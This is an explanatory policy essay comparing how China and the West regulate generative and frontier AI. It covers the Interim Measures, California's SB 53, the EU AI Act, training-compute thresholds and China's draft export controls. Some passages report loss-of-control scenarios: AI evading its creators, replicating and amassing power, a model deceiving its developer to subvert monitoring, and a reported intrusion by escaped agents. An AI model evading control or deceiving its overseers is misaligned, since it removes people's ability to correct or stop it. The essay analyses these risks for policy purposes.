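# How fear of instability and fear of catastrophe produce different AI rules in China and the West

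## The two views of AI risk and the laws built on them

Governments began writing binding rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. China moved first with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), written by seven state bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator of online content, and in force since 15 August 2023. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws with special duties for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The Chinese drafters worried mainly about what a chatbot might tell the public, while Western drafters worried mainly about what a very capable model might help someone do or might do by itself. Their rules differ in whom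 they bind, what companies must test and who can stop a model, although each side has recently taken up some of the other's concerns.

On the first view, the stability framing, the main danger of AI is output or use that disturbs political order, public opinion or social stability. Suppose a popular chatbot tells its users that officials in some city are hiding the death toll of a factory fire, and a crowd gathers outside the town hall. Even a basic model could cause this, because the danger depends on how many people read the answer and what they do next. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans content "undermining national unity and social stability", along with subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Falsehood is a separate item on the list, so the story about the fire could break the rule on stability even if it were true. According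 to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the Chinese government's top priority is to retain control of information.

In the extinction framing, rules should guard against harms as severe as human extinction, whether from AI help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Someone with a little laboratory training who wants to spread a disease mostly lacks skill, and a capable enough model might supply it step by step. Helping one such person is enough to create the danger, and the public may never see the exchange. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe this route to catastrophe together with loss of control, in which an AI evades its creators, acquires resources, replicates itself and amasses power. Extinction is the extreme case, because nothing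 obvious limits the damage if people can no longer correct or shut down such a system. The opening findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as the catastrophic risks that concerned lawmakers.

The same model can look alarming on one view and harmless on the other. A modest chatbot with fifty million users and little ability in biology is a serious concern for a regulator of public opinion. A far stronger model used only by a laboratory's own researchers has no public audience, but people who worry about loss of control would want to examine it.

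Both labels describe an emphasis and fit loosely. The California definitions do not include the word "extinction", and Chinese standards bodies have also written about weapons and loss of control, notably in the AI Safety Governance Framework.

### Models, services, compute and weights

A model is the very large set of numbers that an AI product uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by having a computer repeatedly adjust these numbers using large amounts of text or other data. The frontier laws deal with general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

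A service is something a company builds on a model and offers to users, such as a chatbot, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. One model can support dozens of services, or none if it never leaves the laboratory. The distinction matters legally in China because the Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

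Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. California sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand of them running without a break would take about four months. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

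A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer who publishes them has released an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. Asia Society contrasts this with an API, which lets the provider control and monitor how customers use the model. A company can quickly shut off its API, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

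### Anquan: one word for safety and security

English translations of the Chinese rules differ on whether the rules concern safety or security because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both. English speakers tend to say "safety" when they think of accidents and "security" when they think of attackers, so a translator has to choose one.

GB/T 45654-2025 is the national standard that sets out what a provider of generative AI should check. Its Chinese authors translated its title as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "safety" instead of "security". The translators explain that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Zhang and colleagues keep "security"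 for this standard, but use "safety" in the title of the governance framework from the same standards committee, TC260.

CSET's choice is defensible, though its reasoning would not apply to every use of *anquan*. Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists national security among its purposes, and Article 17 requires a "security assessment" from services that could shape opinion or move people to act. In these articles, *anquan* is closer to protecting the state and public order than to preventing accidents or defending against hackers. An English translation's use of "AI safety" or "security" therefore doesn't show whether the drafters of a Chinese rule had runaway systems in mind. To judge that, one has to look at what the rule requires companies to do.

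### The instruments and their dates

The comparison is based mostly on nine instruments. "Deep synthesis" in the table is the official Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Filing, or *bei'an*, means submitting an algorithm or service to the cyberspace authorities. For public chatbots, filing works much like approval.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Issuer | In force | Binding force |
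|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Recommendation-algorithm rules | CAC and other departments | March 2022 | Binding regulation |
| China | Deep synthesis rules | CAC and other departments | January 2023 | Binding regulation |
| China | Interim Measures | CAC and six other bodies | 15 August 2023 | Binding regulation |
| China | GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260, as drafting committee | 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard, used in filing |
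| European Union | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | European Parliament and Council | 2 August 2025 | Binding regulation |
| European Union | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission, from experts' drafts | Published July 2025 | Voluntary |
| California | SB 53 | State legislature | 1 January 2026 | Binding statute |
| New York | RAISE Act | State legislature | 1 January 2027 | Binding statute |
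| Illinois | SB 315 | State legislature | 1 January 2027; many duties from 2028 | Binding statute |

GB/T 45654-2025 is only a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, in the CSET translation, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, chiefly for services that could sway the public. A company that wants to launch a chatbot therefore has good reason to follow it. The European code is also non-binding, but Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of the most capable models may use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, while those that decline to sign must demonstrate equivalent compliance by other means.

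The American state laws are similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with text that follows California's law, in places word for word. In Illinois, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). That law uses the same template but also requires an audit by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of its most distinctive features. As of October 2026, only California's law is in force. There is no comprehensive federal statute, so "the West" in this comparison means the European Union and three American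 states.

### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk in law

SB 53 turns on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will help in a significant way to cause the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

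- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Each part of the definition narrows it. The risk from a model giving out information does not count if anyone could find that information in much the same form elsewhere. A thousand unconnected thefts of a million dollars each would add up to the required sum but would not be a single incident. Even if the crowd outside the town hall turned violent and left sixty people badly hurt, the case would fall outside the definition, because spreading a rumour is not one of the three listed acts.

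The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also use this definition, with the same numbers. Both exclude a fall in the value of shares from property damage, so a stock market fall alone does not legally count as a catastrophe.

The European term is "systemic risk", and its definition is much looser. Article 3(65) of the AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of money,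 but under Article 51 the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP of computation.

The Code of Practice makes the idea more specific. According to Zhang and colleagues, it singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. California has no counterpart to the last, which is the closest of the four to the Chinese concern with public opinion.

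Neither law makes extinction a legal threshold. Fifty-one serious injuries, about the toll of a bad train crash, are enough to meet California's numerical threshold. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as something on the scale of a major natural disaster, and they find this definition consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's natural-disaster relief plan. The more extreme worry shows in the kinds of event that the lawmakers chose. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody has died or lost money. Lawmakers very likely wrote this clause with loss of control in mind.

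### Where the contrast stops

The contrast applies to the rules each side wrote for generative and frontier AI, but not to their legal systems as a whole.

China's AI rules do more than control political speech. Article 4 of the Interim Measures also requires providers to prevent discrimination by race, faith, sex, age, health and other traits, and to respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Other articles restrict what user data providers may keep and require measures against overreliance or addiction among minors. Asia Society traces two earlier sets of rules to commercial grievances. The recommendation-algorithm rules followed public anger over price discrimination by shopping platforms and the treatment of delivery workers, and the deep synthesis rules followed a wave of deepfakes and related fraud.

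However, these duties are not equally strict. A public-facing service must pass a security review and register its algorithm before launch. For discrimination, Asia Society points out that the law requires no outside assessment and leaves auditing to the provider's own compliance staff. This difference in enforcement is better evidence for the stability framing than the list of banned content, which by itself could support several readings.

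Western governments also regulate online content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act against illegal content and the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. The EU's AI Act has a separate part for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, in which duties depend on what a system is used for rather than how capable the underlying model is.

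## How a feared harm becomes a legal duty

Fear of instability and fear of catastrophe place the danger at different points in a model's life. A bad answer does its damage when someone reads it, but a dangerous capability can exist from the end of training, even if no one outside the company ever uses the model. This seems to explain much of the difference between Chinese and Western law, though the history of the rules suggests other causes too.

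### From a bad answer to a cleared service

Suppose officials worry that a chatbot will tell the public things they don't want people to hear. They can check by asking it questions and reading the answers, without knowing how large the model is or how the company trained it. They care about the finished service, including any filters the company has put around the model, so they regulate whoever offers that service and can leave unreleased models alone.

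Sampling suits this kind of harm because a few thousand questions give a fair idea of how often a service goes wrong, and officials can tolerate an occasional lapse. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes a Chinese draft standard from October 2023 that would have required acceptable answers to over 90 percent of sensitive prompts. That pass mark is reasonable for harm that builds up over many conversations, but far too low for instructions on making a pathogen, where a single bad answer could be enough.

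The argument is weaker at explaining why companies need clearance before launch. Officials who can see bad answers could instead wait for complaints and then impose fines, which is closer to how Western governments treat most online content. Requiring clearance needs a further reason, such as a belief that even a few days of bad answers would do too much harm, or a habit of making companies ask permission first.

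### From a hidden capability to a regulated developer

A model that could guide someone through building a weapon may not show that ability in ordinary conversation. The ability might appear only when a skilled tester asks the right series of questions or gives the model tools and plenty of time. A model could also do harm without being released, if a thief copies the weights from the developer's servers or if the model causes damage while the company is testing it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, by escaped OpenAI agents. Reading samples of a public chatbot's answers would not have prevented that intrusion.

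A regulator who accepts this reasoning has to regulate the developer, which has the model before anyone else does. There are too many models to examine closely, so the regulator uses training compute as an early sign of which ones deserve attention. It then asks for tests that try to draw out dangerous abilities. It also asks developers to protect the weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters.

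California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, took this argument unusually far. According to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, it would have required developers to meet several duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model", including being able to shut the model down completely.

The argument from hidden capability supports stronger powers than the argument from bad answers. If a harm might be irreversible and might occur before release, a government has good reason to seek a say over the model, perhaps even over the training run. Yet the American state laws rely largely on published plans and reports, while China clears public chatbots in advance to prevent harms that are mostly easier to undo. Something besides the feared harm must also affect how much power regulators get.

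### The regulator China already had

One possible explanation for China's AI rules is that the job of writing them went to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose central mission has been online content since its founding in 2014. Sheehan traces the CAC's AI rules to disputes that began well before ChatGPT.

The first was over Toutiao, a ByteDance app that chose news stories by algorithm and had become China's most popular news app by 2016. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and would not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan thinks the party objected mainly because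 it had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm.

The recommendation-algorithm rules grew out of this dispute, and the deep synthesis rules began with alarm over face-swapping videos in 2019. Together they gave the CAC an algorithm registry. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of everything from construction projects to published books, normally as records rather than licences. Under the original rules, a company whose algorithm could sway opinion or mobilise people had to file within ten business days of starting operation.

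In 2023, as chatbots multiplied, officials began accepting filings only once they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. The Interim Measures had not explicitly changed the procedure, but the CAC had begun to use its register as something close to a licence. The legal test was already in a 2018 CAC document, which called for security assessments of internet services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities".

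It is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of the institution's existing role, since people whose job is to police content will tend to see a new technology as a content problem. A case where the stated fear changed but the institution stayed the same helps distinguish them. CNA reports that in September 2024, a framework released under the CAC's guidance included an explicit loss-of-control scenario for the first time. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 followed in April 2025. Zhang and colleagues' description of its 31 risk categories includes content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, but does not include loss of control.

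Chinese regulators were writing about catastrophe while the standard used in filing still dealt mostly with content. This would be expected if regulators turn first to procedures they know, but it could also reflect a time lag or a judgement that loss of control was still far off. A policy issued in May 2026 requires developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

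Some of the CAC's rules have sources other than institutional habit. A magazine exposé set off public anger over delivery workers' conditions, which led to the clause on their pay and rest. China's antitrust regulator probably added the clause on monopolies. One expert advising the CAC pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its own agencies. Sheehan thinks this may have inspired the Chinese registry, which applies to private companies instead.

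### What American law and politics allow

Unlike Chinese officials, American lawmakers who want to license AI models must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. US courts are suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get permission before they publish. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for releasing models as an "administrative" prior restraint, one that works through a permit process with legal safeguards.

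Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, in their view, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They add that federal agencies would need new legislation from Congress to license models.

The law here is unsettled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a challenge to export licences for an encryption program, the district court treated software as speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the dispute. If Mark and Scher are right, the Constitution does not rule out licensing but makes it slow and open to lawsuits.

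A test like China's would probably conflict with American free-speech law. A federal office that refused to approve a chatbot because of its answers about the president would be judging speech by its political viewpoint, which American courts very rarely permit. American lawmakers therefore have a reason to regulate what a model can do rather than the opinions in its answers, whether they worry more about instability or catastrophe.

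Even disclosure duties can face these challenges. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. But he warned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute.

SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have set up a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and his veto message does not mention free speech.

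In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he objected to using a model's cost and training compute to decide whether the bill covered it. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large one. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

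Newsom's objection to the compute threshold is a good one, since compute is probably the weakest part of the argument from hidden capability. But it cannot fully explain his veto. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but attaches lighter duties to it, with no requirement for a shutdown capability before training.

The federal government made a similar choice in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that invites developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

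Officials had considered going further. An early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft allowed up to 90 days for review. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump put off signing that draft because he was worried about American companies' lead over China. The government feared a hidden capability but settled for voluntary review, and it gave competition as the reason.

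The government soon departed from the framework's text. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only.

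The think tank is a critic of the administration, and two episodes barely amount to a system. Still, as with the Chinese registry, officials gained some power to approve models through a procedure that did not formally give it to them.

### Where the leading developers are

The American lead in AI might also explain some of the difference. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead in advanced models. A high compute threshold therefore applies mainly to American companies, and a Chinese government trying to catch up has reason not to restrict research.

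Asia Society reports that the first draft of the Interim Measures had no explicit exemption for research and non-public uses. Officials added one during revision, when they also dropped a requirement to adjust models within three months of learning that certain content had become illegal. The exemption fits the stability framing, but its late addition, alongside other concessions to industry, suggests that the drafters also wanted to help Chinese companies.

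Commercial advantage is a poor guide to how a government will regulate AI, however. Newsom and Trump both treated America's lead as a reason for caution about regulation, yet OpenAI, one of the leading companies, called for mandatory testing by a federal agency before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's position reflects business interests as well as safety concerns, since such reviews would favour large, well-funded firms and might shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. In September 2026, *China Daily*, a state newspaper, similarly called American executives' proposals to slow frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

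Industrial interests did not always prevail in China either. During the rush to match ChatGPT in 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, CNA reports. The government's willingness to hold them back suggests it cared about more than catching up.

The European Union is perhaps the most useful test, because none of the three leading laboratories has its headquarters there and the First Amendment does not apply. Yet the EU also regulates developers and uses training compute as a trigger, with a threshold ten times lower than California's. The EU may be more willing to impose strict rules because they mostly burden foreign companies, but that would not explain as well why it focuses on the capabilities of models. The AI Act also does not require a license before the release of a general-purpose model, so American free-speech law alone can't explain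 why the United States doesn't require one.

### How much the framing explains

The contrast between the two fears is most convincing as an explanation of what regulators examine. Europe and the American states have different constitutions and different stakes in the industry, but both worry about severe harm from very capable models, and both start with the developer and its training compute. China's officials worried about public opinion and started with services offered to the public. Fear is only part of the explanation even here, because China's existing institutions made its approach easier, and American free-speech law discouraged the states from doing the same.

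A country's constitution explains much less about how strict the duties are. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent developers, and Trump's administration revoked it in 2025 in favour of competitiveness, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts. The Constitution stayed the same in those two years, but the new administration was less willing to give up competitiveness for caution.

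The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This power would be comparable in force to the CAC's power to stop models, but it would also apply to models the public has never used, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

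## What brings a model under the rules: public launch or training compute

The Interim Measures apply when someone offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The American state laws and the strictest part of the EU's rules on general-purpose models apply mainly based on how much computation went into training. A Chinese company can stay outside the service rules by limiting who may use its product, without changing the model. A Western developer largely determines whether these rules will cover its model when it decides how big a training run to pay for.

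### Service to the public in mainland China

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services offered to the public and excludes research and internal use. They apply regardless of a model's size or where its servers are. A foreign company that serves the mainland public from abroad has to meet the same rules, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for multinational companies by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

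Regulators look at what each feature does. They treat a program that uses a model in the background to sort or rank documents differently from one that lets users type a question and read a generated answer. Engineering software that has been on sale in China for years may come under the rules for the first time when its maker adds a chat window.

The Interim Measures don't define "the public", so companies that sell AI to other companies can't be sure whether the rules cover them. JT&N describes two views. On the first, a service isn't public if it has a fixed list of business customers, controlled access and purely internal use. On the second, a company serves the public if it sells a standard AI product to any business that wants it, or if its customers build the AI into products for outsiders. On either view, a contract-reading tool that a bank uses only for its own lawyers is probably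 outside the rules, but it probably isn't if the bank also puts it in its customer app.

Article 17 requires the security assessment and filing only for services that also have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC's 2018 rules on internet services apply this phrase to a list of services, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and livestreaming, and to any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to take specific action.

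A chatbot doesn't fit the condition well, since it answers one person at a time and doesn't pass anyone's views on to other users. But the condition seems to exclude very little in practice. JT&N reports that Mercedes-Benz completed a filing in November 2025 for an in-car assistant that handles voice interaction, navigation and cabin controls, though such a product seems very unlikely to start a protest. Companies may file out of caution, but for a public-facing service, the launch appears to matter far more than any finding about its influence.

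### Compute and revenue in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market and adds more for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

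The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The list also includes the number of users, and the law presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access. Europe therefore gives some weight to a model's audience, but only to help decide whether the model is important enough for the extra duties.

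California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model meant to pass that threshold, so it can have duties before it has a product. If the company and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more duties. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same two figures.

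No California official can bring a model under the rules if it falls below the training compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

For a language model, engineers commonly estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads. Processing each token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

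The word "active" matters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The parameters in the other sub-networks aren't used to process that token, so they add nothing to C, although the model can use them for other tokens.

### China's draft export controls of October 2026

One Chinese proposal does use training compute, but it concerns exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over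 key tech* (2026).

The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. Of the 23 in AI, six would face a ban and 17 would need a licence, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One of the licensing entries covers the core technology of large models, which means weights, key checkpoints saved during training, underlying source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. It applies if a model meets any one of three tests:

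- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, traces the first figure, 10^26 operations, to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that SB 53 uses it too. The figure also appeared in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on chips and model weights. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* quotes the reasoning in a December 2024 draft of that rule, which was that government experts expected models trained with this much compute to make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote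 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

So far, the compute test would cover no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs for such models used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four Chinese models meet the parameter test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. More will probably meet it, since several other Chinese companies already have models of around a trillion parameters.

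The ranking test is the vaguest. Rankings can be based on overall performance, specialised ability, number of calls from users worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A fairly small model could therefore need a licence because it placed ninth in a single narrow ranking.

#### Important data is a separate entry

News reports differed on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", the CAC's term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described the restriction as applying to models that were trained on important data and had at least 2 trillion parameters, or that ranked in the top ten. On that reading, a model of that size trained without important data could leave the country freely unless it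 ranked in the top ten.

According to JT&N, Announcement 48 has one entry for models trained on important data and offered as a service, and a separate entry for the core technology of large models, which can qualify on any one of compute, size or ranking. The data entry has two exceptions. The first applies if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and did not materially advance core research in its field, the company took safeguards, and the model does not reproduce the data. The second applies if the important data was lawfully available to the public. JT&N explains that neither exception exempts a model from the core technology entry, which helps confirm that this entry does not require important data.

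Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an English summary by an American law firm, also lists the parameter test and the important-data test separately. KSL's news report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* does not mention important data, but it gives the 2-trillion-parameter test without any condition about training data. A 2-trillion-parameter model would therefore need a licence whatever its training data, and a small model could need one because of its training data alone. The draft proposes a ban for "core data", a more sensitive class.

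#### Exports, online access and open source

The licensing duty depends on whether the technology leaves mainland China. According to the commerce ministry's answers, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website does not count as an export. Lightweight versions that run on a phone or other device are also outside the control. Installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export, even if the same company keeps running it. A company using its own overseas cloud could, however, get an automatic licence. Giving the weights to a foreign customer is also an export, and JT&N warns that this is true even if the company keeps the intellectual property.

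The proposed rule does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to release a restricted model as open source could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would approve more or less as soon as the company reports the export. But ChinaTalk points out that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training code and data preparation private. Unpublished training methods for a 2-trillion-parameter model would still need a licence. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule arrives.

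One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies, even if the export was already under way that day. They must register to sell technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or put its Chinese owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters must give details of the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, as etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports.

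ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration, and thinks officials are gathering data before deciding what to license. It connects the clause on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. It is less clear whether companies must register open-source releases. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could mean such releases, but Akin considers the scope of registration unsettled.

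The comment period closed on 15 November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposals, though its wording suggests the firm wrote it during the consultation. According to the latest published accounts, registration is in force but the new bans and licences are not.

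The ministry justified the AI entries partly by the need to keep AI under human control and out of the hands of malicious groups. ChinaTalk reads the entry on frontier models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and the entry's design supports that reading. A model that exceeds all three thresholds can still serve anyone in the world from a data centre in China, with no test of what it can do, so the entry seems poorly suited to preventing a dangerous model from helping someone build a weapon. The ministry's explanation fits some other entries better, such as the ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure.

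### One model under every rule

Suppose a Chinese company trains a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 60 billion are active for any one token. It trains the model on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

The example is not far-fetched. Alibaba has a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and the name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active.

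| Rule | Test | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | Service to the mainland public | Covered if the company launches a public service, at any size |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Over the line by 44 percent, if the model is on the EU market |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP, then revenue above $500 million | At about one-seventh of the line, so not covered |
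| China's draft export controls | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Licence needed for unpublished core technology, because of the parameters |

In the three states, training this model would not make the company a frontier developer, even if its revenue were $50 billion a year. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same design, the company would have to train on about 278 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many.

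Changing the design has a much larger effect. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, training on the same 40 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, far above every compute threshold in the table. A model with only 60 billion parameters, all of them active, would take exactly as much compute as the original. Europe's presumption and the American definitions treat the original and this smaller model alike, although the original has forty times as many parameters and is very likely more capable. Of the four tests, only the Chinese export draft separates them by size.

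The results also depend on what the company does next. If it opens a chatbot to mainland users and stays out of Europe, only the Chinese service rules apply. If it gives the model only to its own researchers, none of the rules in the table is likely to apply. If it publishes the weights under an automatic licence, they become public technology and the export controls no longer cover them.

### What each trigger misses

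Models that a company uses only internally are the clearest gap in the Chinese service rules. A developer could use such a model to write most of its code or run its experiments, and the Interim Measures would give the CAC no authority over it. The export draft would not cover the model either, unless the technology crossed the border.

Europe's position is closer to China's than its compute threshold suggests. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of its recitals also excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could probably keep a very large model unreleased for some time without taking on the duties attached to systemic risk. The American state laws best match the fear of losing control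 of a model before its release, because they apply from the start of training and California expressly asks large developers to assess the risk from internal use.

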